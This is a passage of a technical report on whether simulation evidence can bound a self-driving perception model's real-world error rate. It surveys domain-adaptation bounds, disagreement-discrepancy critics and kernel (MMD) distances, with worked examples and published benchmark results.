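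This creates a bad incentive in a safety case, since a company that puts less effort into its discriminator reports a better bound. A reviewer can test the reported value by training other discriminators of the permitted form on the same frames. If one of them does better, the reported value is wrong, but failing to find a better one doesn't prove the value is right. A successful discriminator also doesn't prove that the detector is unsafe. If every simulated frame has a faint green tint, a discriminator may separate simulated frames from real ones perfectly while the detector works equally well on both. The bound is then vacuous, and q remains unknown.

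The search can be exhaustive when the class is very simple, such as when H contains only the detector under test with different thresholds on its confidence score. Two such classifiers disagree when the score falls between their thresholds, so a computer can sort the scores and check every interval. This gives the exact supremum for the sample, and the allowance is minimal. But h* must come from the same class, and changing the threshold can't fix a detector that gives high scores to shadows.

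The two terms trade off in this way for any H. In the extreme case, H contains only "always yes" and "always no". The divergence is then 0 whatever the two worlds look like, but if 30% of frames in each contain a pedestrian, λ is 0.6. Adding classifiers to H never raises λ and never lowers the divergence. Redko and colleagues show how the divergence can rise, using two intermingled samples that a linear discriminator fails to separate but a non-linear one separates fairly well. A team that picks H after seeing the estimates can make the measured divergence as small as it likes while raising λ, which it can't measure.

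### What unlabelled frames cannot reveal

λ can be large even when simulated and real images look alike. As an extreme example, suppose a classifier uses images of the road ahead to predict whether full braking will stop the car before an obstacle. In the simulator, light-coloured road is dry and dark road is wet and slippery, so the car stops only on light road. On the real route, clear ice covers the light road and the dark road is fresh, dry asphalt, so the outcomes are reversed. The camera images are exactly the same in both worlds, and half of them show light road.

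A classifier that outputs yes for light road and no for dark is right in every simulated trial and wrong in every real one, so p = 0 and q = 1. Because the simulated and real images match exactly, every discriminator has an error of 50%, and the divergence is 0 for any class. Any classifier that uses only the image gives the same output for a given image in both worlds, and that output is right in one and wrong in the other. Its two error rates therefore add up to 1, so λ = 1. The bound gives q ≤ 0 + 0 + 1, which is true but uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. An assessor who drops λ as negligible would get q ≤ 0 and wrongly report that the classifier never fails.

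In a milder version, friction reverses the outcome for only 1% of images. Then λ and q are both 0.01, and the unlabelled images are still identical. To support a target of 1 in 1,000, an assessor has to defend the claim that λ is below 0.001, not just that it is small.

Such a claim is demanding even when nothing is reversed, because λ also counts ordinary mistakes. If every network in H is wrong on at least one real frame in 1,000, perhaps because parked vans hide some pedestrians almost completely, λ is at least 0.001 and the target is out of reach before anyone measures a divergence. There is also a circularity. If the detector under test is itself the best compromise in H, then λ = p + q, and the bound becomes

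q ≤ 2p + q + ½d_HΔH

This is true but useless, because q appears on both sides. Redko and colleagues make the same comparison for a class with a single member, where the bound of Mansour and colleagues reduces to q plus the discrepancy. That bound is smaller but no more informative.

Ben-David and colleagues treat λ as negligible in their review experiment on the grounds that a single good classifier probably exists, one that counts positive and negative words regardless of the product. Similarly, people recognise pedestrians in both rendered and real images, so the correct answer plausibly depends on the image in the same way in both. But this doesn't show that any network in H has an error rate of 1 in 1,000 or less, because the people who label the frames are not in H.

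### Why covariate shift is not enough

Covariate shift requires each input to have the same correct answer in both worlds, which rules out the friction example. It does not justify neglecting λ, though engineers often cite it as the reason for doing so. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proved that covariate shift and a small HΔH-divergence do not guarantee successful learning without a small λ. Covariate shift and a small λ are likewise not enough without a small HΔH-divergence.

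The theorem about λ applies to any class of finite VC dimension over an infinite set of inputs. However small the divergence must be, there are simulated and real input distributions that meet that requirement and on which every learning method can fail. For any method and any number of labelled simulated and unlabelled real examples, there is a set of correct answers, consistent with covariate shift, for which the method has at least a 50% chance of producing a classifier that is wrong on at least half of the real inputs. The companion theorem proves the same result when λ is small but the divergence is not.

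A small case based on one of their constructions shows how this happens. Let the inputs be whole numbers from 0 to 1,999, and let H contain the threshold classifiers, which output yes below some value and no from there on. The simulated inputs are the odd numbers, for which the correct output is always no, and the real inputs are the even numbers, for which it is always yes. Covariate shift holds because no number is both a simulated and a real input. Any two threshold classifiers disagree on an interval, and the counts of odd and even numbers in any interval differ by at most one, so ½d_HΔH is 1/1,000. The classifier that always outputs no has p = 0 and q = 1. Almost all of that difference is in λ, which is 0.999.

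Correct answers that alternate from one number to the next look contrived, and in 2007 Ben-David and colleagues wrote that they did not expect such cases in realistic problems with a rich enough class. The worry is more serious for images, because covariate shift constrains only inputs that can occur in both simulation and reality, and a rendered image is very unlikely to match a photograph in every pixel. The assumption may then be true simply because the two sets of images do not overlap, in which case it rules nothing out. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues accordingly describe it as "rather weak".

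The theorems concern learning, but the same obstacle applies to evaluation. Suppose the correct answer for the even numbers were no instead of yes. The labelled simulated data and the unlabelled real data would be the same, but the real error of the "always no" classifier would be 0 instead of 1. Any method that uses only these data must give the same bound in both cases, and that bound has to be 1 to be valid in both.

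Stronger assumptions help, but adaptation can still require very large samples. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012), Ben-David and Urner consider strong conditions on how the two distributions relate, and also assume that a small class contains a perfect classifier for the target. The required sample sizes still grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, and a grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels has about 10 to the power 24,082 possible values. They also describe settings in which most of the required examples can be unlabelled real ones.

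Reweighting the simulated data to match real inputs does not avoid the problem either. In another of the 2010 constructions, simulated inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and real inputs fall only in the top 1%. The correct answer in simulation is yes everywhere except between 0.97 and 0.99. The threshold classifier with the fewest simulated errors answers no from 0.97 upwards. Reweighting counts only the top 1%, where the simulated answers are yes, so the resulting classifier answers yes there. If the real answers are also yes, reweighting turns a classifier that is always wrong into one that is always right. If the real answers are no, it does the reverse. Covariate shift holds only in the first case, but the data available before deployment are identical in both, so they can't be used to tell which case applies.

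### Features that hide the domain

Some training methods deliberately push the discriminator's error towards 50%. In a domain-adversarial network, one part turns each image into a list of features, a second uses the features to answer the question, and a third, the discriminator, classifies them as simulated or real. Training adjusts the first part to keep the second part's error on simulated images low and the discriminator's error high. The result can look like ideal evidence for a safety case, with a low p and almost no divergence.

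The bound still holds for classifiers that use these features, but λ is now defined over those classifiers, and training may have raised it. Chen and colleagues describe λ as a constant that does not depend on the classifier, which is correct for fixed inputs but not while training changes the features.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example on a line. Simulated inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the correct answer is yes above −½. Real inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is yes below 1½. A classifier that answers yes between −½ and 1½ is right on all of them, so λ is 0. Now suppose the feature adds 1 to each simulated input and subtracts 1 from each real one. Both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no discriminator can separate them. But the correct answer is now yes above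 ½ for simulated inputs and yes below ½ for real ones. The simulated and real error rates of any classifier that uses this feature therefore add up to 1, so λ has risen from 0 to 1.

Before the change, a discriminator could have separated the inputs perfectly, which would have shown that the bound was vacuous. The bound is just as vacuous afterwards, but the cause is now in a term that nobody measures. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, also from 2019, reaches a similar conclusion through small examples in which many of these methods achieve their training objective perfectly while the real error is arbitrarily bad. A reviewer who sees a discriminator error near 50% should therefore ask whether the engineers measured it on raw images or on learned features.

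Zhao and colleagues also prove that hiding the domain must cause errors when the correct answers have different frequencies in the two worlds. Simulations often contain more hazards than real traffic. For example, pedestrians might appear in 50% of simulated frames and 5% of real ones. If the features have the same distribution in both worlds, the detector reports a pedestrian equally often in both. A detector with a simulated error of 0.1% reports one in at least 49.9% of simulated frames, and so in at least 49.9% of real frames. Only 5% of real frames contain a pedestrian, so the detector is wrong on at least 44.9% of them.

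Their theorem covers features that hide the domain only partly. It measures differences by the Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that runs from 0 to 1:

p + q ≥ ½ (distance between answer frequencies − distance between features)²

The inequality applies when the first distance is at least as large as the second. For perfectly hidden domains and the frequencies above, it gives a joint error of at least 0.10, much weaker than the 0.45 from direct counting. Zhao and colleagues say that their bound is not necessarily the tightest. It also gives no useful information when the frequencies match. In their example on the line, half of the answers are yes in both worlds, so the inequality gives a lower bound of 0, while the true joint error is 1. Engineers can remove one source of error by generating pedestrians at the real frequency, but they cannot conclude from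 this that λ is small.

Their experiments used domain-adversarial training on three collections of handwritten or photographed digits, which contain the ten digits in different proportions. In four transfers between collections, accuracy on the target rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source kept improving. This agrees with the theory, although the decline alone does not prove that the mismatched proportions caused it. An engineer who watched only the source accuracy and the discriminator would have kept training as the target error grew.

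### Ways to defend a small λ

If covariate shift holds and H contains the rule that gives the correct answer to every input, λ is zero because that rule has no errors in either world. Both assumptions are necessary. Zhao and colleagues propose a bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the two worlds' correct answers, which is zero under covariate shift. Without the requirement that H contain the correct rule, this bound would be 0.001 for the "always no" classifier in the odd and even numbers example, although its real error is 1. An assessor cannot verify from unlabelled data that H contains the correct rule. A very large H makes this assumption more believable but brings back a divergence that nobody can certify.

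Adding inputs is a more practical defence. Suppose the car in the friction example also measures grip, say from small differences in wheel speed, and H contains one classifier that uses road colour and another that uses measured grip. The grip classifier is right both in simulation and on the road, so λ falls from 1 to 0. But the two classifiers always agree in simulation and always disagree on the road, so ½d_HΔH rises from 0 to 1. The bound for the colour classifier is still 1, but engineers can now detect the problem from unlabelled recordings and correct the simulator's combinations of colour and grip. Learned features that hide the domain have the opposite effect, making the problem harder to detect from unlabelled recordings.

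This approach depends on someone thinking of the missing variable. An assessor can check that the recordings contain grip, temperature or tyre wear, but not that the list is complete. The bound can also be very loose for a good design. The grip classifier never fails, but its bound is still 1 because the same divergence applies to every classifier in H.

The remaining defence is to label some real data, which can give an upper bound on λ. Because λ is the smallest joint error in H, it cannot exceed the joint error of any classifier in H. Engineers might train one such classifier, h′, on labelled simulated and real frames, then test it on fresh frames of both kinds. If h′ makes no mistakes on 2,995 independent real frames, its real error is at most 0.001 at 95% confidence, and λ is at most 0.001 plus the simulated error of h′. Of the defences discussed here, only this one gives an assessor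 a number with a stated confidence.

However, the same frames can test the deployed detector directly. If it also makes no mistakes on them, then q ≤ 0.001 follows without a simulator, a divergence or λ. If it does make mistakes, the assessor has observed real failures and needs to count them. Ben-David and colleagues make a similar point about training, that with enough target data to estimate λ accurately, there would be no need to adapt a source classifier. For a class with VC dimension 1,601 and a total gap of 0.715 between the two sources, they calculate that once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples, their bound is lowest when training ignores the source data, however much there is.

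Checking λ could still be useful when a company releases many versions of a detector. Since λ depends on H and the two worlds, not on a particular version, one check covers every network in the class, including versions that the developers tuned after seeing the results. Direct testing loses its guarantee under such tuning, but if the developers fix the versions beforehand, it needs only the small correction for testing several versions on the same data. The λ approach also needs a certified upper bound on the divergence, which is harder to get for a large network than the check on λ.

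Recent theory makes better use of real labels but still needs them. Vural and Karaca (2025), in *A Unified Analysis of Generalization and Sample Complexity for Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation*, study methods that map simulated and real data to shared features. They bound the expected real loss by a weighted sum of the simulated and real training losses plus the distance between the two sets of features. The number of examples this requires grows at most with the square of the network's depth and width. When real labels are scarce, they recommend weighting the real loss in proportion to the square root of the number of labelled real examples. Those labels provide the information about the real world that λ represents, so the result gives no way to estimate λ from unlabelled frames.

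Much of the difficulty comes from requiring a guarantee for every classifier in H. An assessor approves only one detector, and a bound for that detector alone can replace λ with an assumption about how the detector's errors relate to its disagreements with other classifiers.

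## Bounding one perception model without real labels

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, bound the real error of one trained classifier using labelled simulated inputs and unlabelled real ones. Their method keeps the deployed classifier fixed and searches for one other classifier that disagrees with it on real inputs, whereas the HΔH-divergence takes a supremum over all pairs of classifiers. An assumption about the correct labels replaces λ, which is why the title includes "almost".

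### From an identity to a bound

Let h be the deployed classifier, such as the pedestrian detector, and h′ any other classifier of the same inputs. The disagreement discrepancy is how much more often the two disagree on real inputs than on simulated ones:

Δ(h, h′) = Q(h ≠ h′) − P(h ≠ h′)

Now let y be the true labelling function, the rule that gives the correct answer for every input in both worlds. An error is a disagreement with y, so p = P(h ≠ y) and q = Q(h ≠ y). It follows that

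q = p + Δ(h, y)

Nobody can compute Δ(h, y) without real labels. But Δ(h, h′) needs no labels at all, because it only compares the answers of two known classifiers. If engineers can find an h′, called the critic, whose discrepancy is at least as large as that of y, then q ≤ p + Δ(h, h′). The search goes as follows:

1. Freeze the detector.
2. Train the critic to give the same answer as the detector on simulated inputs and a different answer on real ones. Rosenfeld and Garg use a single linear layer, which reads either the frozen network's internal features or its logits, the raw scores from which the network picks an answer.
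3. Repeat the training from several starting points and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out inputs.
4. Add that discrepancy to the detector's simulated error, along with an allowance for sampling.

Suppose the detector is wrong on 0.2% of simulated frames, and the critic disagrees with it on 1% of simulated frames and 13% of real ones. Then Δ is 0.12 and the bound is 0.122 plus the allowance.

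This bound can be much tighter than the older ones. Rosenfeld and Garg give an example in which a straight line separates all the simulated points from all the real ones, so the HΔH-divergence is at its maximum and the bound based on it is vacuous. But the best linear critic reaches a discrepancy of only about 0.5 against the trained classifier, and the new bound is also about 0.5.

### What the bound assumes about the correct answers

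The identity holds only under covariate shift, where both worlds share one labelling function. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, derive a version without this condition, in which λ returns as an extra term. In the earlier icy road example, the images are identical in both worlds, so Δ is 0 for every critic that reads them. If an assessor leaves out λ, the method gives a value only slightly above p = 0 for a classifier that is always wrong on the road.

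The second assumption is that

Δ(h, y) ≤ Δ(h, h′)

for the deployed detector h and the critic h′ that training actually found. The true labelling function does not have to belong to the critic's class, and the critic does not have to resemble it or disagree with the detector on the same frames. The critic's discrepancy only has to be as large. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is plausible because training picks the critic to contradict the detector, whereas the correct answers were fixed without regard to it. If the correct answers were really the worst possible, they note, classifiers would have an accuracy of exactly zero on new data.

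Substituting the identity into the assumption gives q ≤ p + Δ(h, h′), which is the conclusion. Rosenfeld and Garg state that the assumption and the bound are equivalent, apart from sampling terms. The critic therefore gives the assessor a more concrete claim to defend, but does not by itself prove anything about q. The claim is that the real correct answers are no worse for this detector than the worst simple rule that roughly matches it in simulation. This is false in the earlier example with odd and even numbers, where the best threshold critic has a discrepancy of 1/1,000 against the "always no" classifier and the true labels have a discrepancy of 1.

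A larger critic class makes the assumption more likely to hold but loosens the bound. When Rosenfeld and Garg limited the critic to fewer and fewer combinations of the network's features, the bound kept falling until the true error exceeded it for a large share of the shifts. They also found that critics from classes that are too small take longer in training to reach agreement with the detector in simulation, which can serve as a warning. A score based on this correlates roughly with how loose the bound is, but they describe it as "by no means perfect".

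Real labels can be used to check the assumption afterwards. Among shifts with at least 500 real test images, Rosenfeld and Garg could confirm it with near certainty in 55.7% of cases for critics that take features as input and 25.7% for critics that take logits. The other cases remained undecided. This check helps little with a new deployment, because the same labels can be used to measure q directly.

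### The sampling term

With n simulated and m real inputs, the allowance at confidence 1 − δ is

√[(n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm)]

With 10,000 simulated inputs, 10,000 real inputs and 99% confidence, the allowance for sampling error adds 3.4 percentage points to the bound. Reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 11.5 million inputs of each kind. Simulated inputs contribute more to the allowance than real ones because each one affects both the error estimate and the disagreement estimate. With unlimited simulated inputs, the allowance is 1.5 points for 10,000 real frames, and reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 2.3 million real frames. That is 32 hours of video at 20 frames a second, or more, since consecutive frames are not independent.

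A sharper formula would help if the critic rarely disagreed with the detector. If a critic fixed in advance disagreed on none of 4,600 fresh real frames, the binomial limit would put Δ below 0.001 at 99% confidence. But training searches for a critic that disagrees often. When Rosenfeld and Garg compared ways of training the critic, their own method gave an average discrepancy of 0.33 on held-out data. Using more frames would make the estimate of such a discrepancy more precise, but wouldn't make the discrepancy smaller.

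### Tests on image benchmarks

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image benchmarks that cover everyday objects, satellite pictures and medical scans. Each benchmark pairs a labelled source with shifted targets, such as data from later years or other hospitals. The targets also have labels, so the researchers could compare every bound with the true error. They set δ to 0.01 and trained classifiers in five ways, two of them domain-adversarial.

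In the table, coverage is the share of cases in which the true error was at or below the predicted error, and mean error is the average gap between them. The last row shows a competing method, which counts the real inputs where the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold set on source data.

| Method | Mean error, ordinary training | Coverage, ordinary training | Mean error, domain-adversarial | Coverage, domain-adversarial |
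|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 0.281 | 100% | 0.192 | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 0.150 | 98.9% | 0.094 | 75.0% |
| Critic on logits, no sampling allowance | 0.083 | 75.6% | 0.064 | 41.7% |
| Thresholded confidence | 0.067 | 30.0% | 0.084 | 18.3% |

The competing method comes closer on average but underestimates the error in most cases, so it can't serve as an upper bound. With ordinary training, the logit critic underestimated the error only about once, by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. This improves on bounds that are almost always vacuous, but the average excess of 15 percentage points is still 150 times a safety target of 1 failure in 1,000. Part of the excess comes from small samples, since some targets had as few as 68 test images, for which the allowance is at least 0.18.

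The third row gives reason to doubt the second, because coverage under ordinary training drops from 98.9% to 75.6% without the allowance. Sampling noise could explain the extra violations, but the assumption could also be failing in small ways that the allowance happened to cover. If so, collecting more data would make the bound less reliable, because the allowance would shrink and the failures would remain.

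Domain-adversarial training directly undermines the assumption. Any critic can be turned into a discriminator that labels an input "simulated" when the detector and critic agree and "real" when they disagree. This discriminator's balanced error is (1 − Δ)/2, so a critic with a large discrepancy gives a good discriminator. If training leaves all such discriminators near chance, Δ is small for every critic, whatever the true error. The extreme case is the earlier example on a line, where the shifted features overlap perfectly but the answers are reversed. The classifier in that example has p = 0 and q = 1, yet every critic that uses the feature gives a discrepancy of 0, and with 10,000 inputs from each world the method certifies an error of at most 3.4%.

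Rosenfeld and Garg point out that this failure can be predicted from the assumption alone, which is an advantage over methods whose conditions nobody can state. A reviewer can ask how the engineers trained the network and reject the bound if they used domain-adversarial training. The reviewer should not take reassurance from the feature critic's 100% coverage, because in the example on the line, training aligned the features themselves.

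### Training a stronger critic

As with any discriminator, a badly trained critic makes the bound too low. Engineers cannot train a critic on disagreement itself, which jumps between 0 and 1, so they use a smooth substitute loss. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) that Rosenfeld and Garg's loss can produce the wrong critic when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic.

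The problem arises for inputs that occur in both simulation and reality but are somewhat more common in reality. Disagreeing on such an input raises Δ, because it adds more disagreement on real data than on simulated data. The old loss compares the score of the detector's answer with the average score of all the other classes. The ideal critic under this loss spreads its probability evenly over those other classes, so the detector's answer can still have the highest score. With ten classes, this happens for inputs between 1 and 1.8 times as common in reality as in simulation.

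Marchant and colleagues instead use −log(1 − s), where s is the probability that the critic gives to the detector's answer. This loss pushes s towards zero without constraining how the critic divides the remaining probability among the other classes. They proved that minimizing it gives the largest possible discrepancy in the limit of unlimited data and an unrestricted critic. The old and new losses are equivalent for two classes, so the correction matters for a network that must tell pedestrians, cyclists and cars apart but not for a yes-or-no pedestrian detector.

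They repeated the benchmark tests with both losses on 130 combinations of shift and model. The corrected loss found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. Among domain-adversarial models, it reduced the number of false bounds from 13 to 6. Rosenfeld and Garg had reported that false bounds stayed within the permitted rate δ, but in the repeated tests both losses produced them more often than that when δ was small, as it would be in a safety case.

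Marchant and colleagues also trained new models on eight of the benchmarks and a set of wildlife photographs, and published each result separately. Some of the bounds for unaltered images were:

| Shift | True error | Bound with old loss | Bound with corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs to a newly collected set | 0.093 | 0.194 | 0.287 |
| Object categories to unseen subtypes | 0.465 | 0.484 | 0.442 |
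| Satellite images to later years | 0.471 | 0.745 | 0.953 |
| Wildlife cameras to new locations | 0.265 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Product pictures to real photographs | 0.246 | 0.974 | 1.000 |

Of the 17 bounds that used the corrected loss, seven were vacuous and the lowest was 0.287. One, in the second row, was false, although the old loss gave a valid bound there. Marchant and colleagues warn against reading much into single rows because they ran each pair only once. Still, better training of the critic mostly raises the bound, which fits the theory, so some of the earlier tightness came from critics that fell short of the maximum.

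The same researchers then tested the claim that nobody picks the correct answers to defeat the detector. They altered some of the target images to make the bound fall below the true error, changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range. As the share of altered images grew, the bounds increasingly underestimated the error. With half of the newly collected photographs altered, the true error was 0.357 and the corrected bound was 0.285. An assessor who expects deliberate interference with the cameras therefore can't rely on this method.

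Mishra and Liu instead make the critic less pessimistic. Where simulated and real inputs overlap, training pushes the critic to both agree and disagree with the detector on similar inputs, which they argue makes it more pessimistic than necessary. Their variant first trains a discriminator to estimate the probability that an input is real rather than simulated. It then multiplies the reward for disagreement on each real input by that probability, so real inputs that look simulated hardly count. This requires the further assumption that, within the overlap, the detector's errors contribute no more to q than to p.

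With ordinary training and logits, the variant reduced the mean error from 0.153 to 0.119, but coverage fell from 98.9% to 93.4%. The resulting violation rate of 6.6% is well above the 1% permitted at δ = 0.01. Mishra and Liu suspect that their discriminator sometimes overestimates the overlap. The variant may suit someone who wants a good forecast of accuracy, but as an upper bound it has the same problem as the older divergences, because a poor discriminator can lower the bound.

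### The benchmark with rendered images

Only one of the 11 benchmarks, VisDA (also called Syn2Real), resembles the move from simulation to the real world. It trains on computer renderings of objects and tests on two sets of real images. Rosenfeld and Garg pool its results with those of the other benchmarks, as do Mishra and Liu, but some of the VisDA results can be inferred from the totals. The feature critic covered every case, including every VisDA case under all five training methods. Under ordinary training, the logit critic failed at most about once in total, so it failed at most about once on VisDA. Under domain-adversarial training it failed in a quarter of all cases, and we can't tell from the totals how many of those failures were on VisDA.

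The results also don't show how tight the VisDA bounds were. Marchant and colleagues left VisDA out of their separate results because they considered it similar to OfficeHome, a benchmark in which the style of the images changes. On OfficeHome's three shifts, the true errors were 0.246, 0.457 and 0.619. The corrected loss gave a bound of 1.000 for all three, and the old loss gave 0.974 or more. If VisDA behaves like OfficeHome, the bounds hold for rendered images mainly because they are close to vacuous. VisDA also consists of pictures of objects, so even good results on it would not be about road scenes.

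### From benchmark coverage to one deployment

The 98.9% coverage describes a collection of benchmarks, but an assessor has one detector and one road network, and the bound for that detector either holds or doesn't. The confidence level 1 − δ accounts only for random sampling error, not for the chance that the assumption is false.

The assessor could turn coverage into a probability for the next deployment only by treating that deployment as a random draw from the same population as the benchmarks. The published percentages correspond to about 90 cases with ordinary training. If these were independent draws, a record with no violations, like that of the feature critic, would put the violation rate below 3.3% at 95% confidence. But the 90 cases reuse the same images with different training methods, and several shifts share a source. If only the 11 benchmarks count as independent, the limit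 rises to 24%. Neither figure applies to a population the benchmarks do not represent, and none of the benchmarks contains driving or robot data.

Coverage on large errors is also weak evidence about small ones. In the separate results of Marchant and colleagues, the lowest true error was 8.8%. A bound can exceed the true error there by 10 percentage points even if it doesn't account for some rare type of input. Suppose a detector fails on 0.1% of real frames, and every failure is on a frame showing people in wheelchairs. Those failures would have almost no effect on benchmark coverage, but they would account for all the failures allowed by a target of 1 in 1,000.

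### Classification errors and failures on the road

The benchmarks count one answer per image and weight all mistakes equally. On the road, a missed pedestrian and a false alarm have different consequences, but an overall error rate doesn't distinguish them. If 5% of frames contain a pedestrian, an overall error rate of 0.001 is compatible with missing the pedestrian in 2% of those frames.

The identity can be adapted to misses. The real rate of missed pedestrians equals the simulated rate plus the difference between the two worlds in how often h outputs no and y outputs yes. Engineers could train a critic to output yes where the detector outputs no, and to do so more often on real frames than on simulated ones. The assumption would then concern only misses, but the benchmark results would no longer support it because they all measure total error. The identity also extends to errors in the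 positions, sizes and speeds that detectors report, but the training losses above were designed for classes.

Extending the bound from frames to journeys is harder still. In the earlier example of one-minute journeys, the share of journeys that fail can be up to 120 times the miss rate per frame, so any bound per frame above 0.0083 is vacuous for journeys. The sampling allowance for 10,000 frames from each world is already four times that limit. The lowest bound among the 17 separate results, with either the old or the corrected loss, was 0.154. A critic for single frames provides no evidence about how errors cluster, so it cannot reduce the factor of 120.

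Engineers can still use the critic to decide which real frames to label first. If it matches the detector on nearly all simulated frames but contradicts it on 13% of real ones, the simulated labels do not determine the correct answers for those real frames, and the detector may be wrong on some of them. To estimate q, the engineers also need to label a random sample of the frames on which the two classifiers agree, because the error rate on the disputed frames alone does not estimate it.

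## Kernel distances for systems tested part by part

The critic method evaluates a single perception model, but a car's failure rate depends on how its parts work together. Different suppliers often make and test those parts, so engineers may have bench measurements of the distance sensor, the controller and the brakes but no data from real runs of the assembled car. Reeb and colleagues combine such measurements with a simulator of the whole system to calculate a bound on q. They measure the difference between simulation and reality with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

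### The distance and its estimate

A kernel k gives a similarity score to any two trials. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 for identical trials and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ. The MMD compares the average similarity within each world with the average similarity between the two worlds:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2E k(x, y)

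Here x and x′ are independent simulated trials, y and y′ are independent real ones, and E stands for the average. If P and Q are the same, the three averages are equal and the MMD is 0. With the Gaussian kernel, the MMD never exceeds √2.

Like the other integral probability metrics, the MMD is a supremum over a class of functions, but it has an exact formula. Engineers estimate it by averaging the kernel over pairs of recorded trials. This requires no training, so it avoids the underestimate that can occur when a discriminator's training stops too early.

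The sampling error is also easy to limit. Nemmour, Kremer and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Distributionally Robust Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Optimization with Finite-Sample Guarantee*, use a known result that, for the Gaussian kernel, a sample of N trials lies within

√(1/N) + √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

of the distribution that produced it, with probability 1 − δ. For 10,000 trials and 95% confidence this is 0.034, whether a trial consists of three sensor readings or a million pixels. Estimates of the Wasserstein distance typically get much worse as the number of dimensions grows. Halving the error takes four times as many trials for the MMD, but about 1,000 times as many for the Wasserstein distance in ten dimensions.

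However, the MMD depends heavily on the kernel's width. In the earlier friction example, a car stops 4 centimetres later on the road than in the simulator. The MMD between these two stopping distances is 1.41 with a width of 1 centimetre, 0.04 with a width of 1 metre and 0.0004 with a width of 100 metres. As *Consistent Kernel Mean Estimation for Functions of Random Variables* (2016) points out, all distributions start to look the same as the width grows. An MMD of 0.0004 is therefore not evidence of a good simulator until someone converts it into a failure rate.

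### Why the MMD cannot be added to p

For a function f in the kernel's function space, the averages under P and Q differ by at most the norm of f times the MMD. The 0/1 failure function lies outside the Gaussian kernel's space, because every function in that space is smooth and the failure function jumps from 0 to 1. Even constant functions lie outside this space, as the review *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) notes. The bound therefore doesn't give q ≤ p + MMD, which would follow if the failure function had a norm of 1 in the space.

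The naive sum can be far below the real failure rate. Suppose an obstacle is 25 metres away, and the car always stops after 24.999 metres in the simulator but would always need 25.001 metres on the road. The simulated failure rate p is then 0, and the real failure rate q is 1. With a kernel width of 1 metre, the MMD is 0.002, so adding it to p gives a supposed upper bound of 0.2% when the real failure rate is 100%.

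The kernel's description of a distribution determines the failure rate. Kanagawa and Fukumizu (2014), in *Recovering Distributions from Gaussian RKHS Embeddings*, prove that the probability of an interval can be recovered from an estimate of that description as the estimate becomes exact. So an MMD of exactly zero would guarantee equal failure rates, but when the MMD is small and positive, no fixed multiple of it limits the difference between them.

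A valid conversion requires the highest failure rate of any distribution within an MMD of ε from the simulated one. Nemmour and colleagues express this worst case through smooth functions that are nowhere below the failure function. The average of such a function under Q is at least q, so q is at most the function's average under P plus ε times the norm of its non-constant part. A steeper function follows the failure function's jump more closely but has a larger norm, and the lowest bound obtainable from these functions is the exact worst case. Nemmour and colleagues call the exact calculation intractable in practice, because the smooth function has to stay above the failure function at every possible trial.

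Even an exact conversion can't be very tight. Suppose we replace a share w of the simulated trials with failures of any kind. This moves the distribution by an MMD of at most w√2, so an ambiguity set of radius ε always contains a distribution with a failure rate of at least

p + (1 − p)ε/√2

For a target of 1 in 1,000, ε must therefore be below 0.0014 even if p is zero. By the sampling formula above, reaching that radius takes about 6 million real trials, even if simulation is unlimited and matches reality perfectly. Counting failures directly would take 2,995 real trials without a failure. The kernel method is therefore worth using only if its real data are much cheaper to collect than those trials, as recordings of inputs or bench tests of single parts can be.

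Nemmour and colleagues consider the formula too cautious and propose estimating the radius by resampling the data (the bootstrap). For 100 draws from a normal distribution, their result corresponds to an MMD of about 0.11, a third of the 0.34 from the formula. A radius three times smaller would cut the number of trials from 6 million to about 660,000. But the bootstrap's confidence level becomes exact only as the sample size grows without limit, which is a weakness in a safety case.

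### Passing a bound from part to part

Reeb and colleagues assume that each part turns input signals into output signals, and that the last part produces a score, with a failure whenever the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a car's sensor measures the distance to an obstacle, its controller chooses one brake pressure, and its brakes determine the stopping distance. The engineers have a simulation model of each part and a set of real measurements of each part on its own, such as 100 pairs of brake pressure and stopping distance from a test rig. The calculation goes as follows:

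1. Run the whole simulator and record every signal that passes between parts.
2. Put an upper limit on the MMD between the simulated and real inputs to the whole system, using unlabelled real data.
3. Take the real measurements of the first part and give each input–output pair a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Search for the weights that put the outputs as far as possible from the simulated outputs, while keeping the inputs within the permitted MMD of the simulated inputs.
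4. Use the largest output MMD found as the permitted input MMD for the next part, and repeat until the last part.
5. Divide the range of possible scores into a fine grid. Among all distributions on the grid within the permitted MMD of the simulated scores, find the one with the largest share beyond the threshold. That share is the bound on q.

In the 25-metre example, the last step would find the distribution in which every car stops after 25.001 metres, provided the grid is fine enough, and would correctly return 100%. To get bounds below 100%, Reeb and colleagues assume that real scores beyond the threshold become steadily rarer, and that the probabilities of neighbouring real scores differ by no more than a set amount. The first assumption is false if, for example, most cars stop within 25 metres but those on ice slide for about 60, because the real scores then have a second peak beyond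 the threshold. The second can also be false, because the set amount comes from a histogram of simulated scores, and real scores may vary more sharply.

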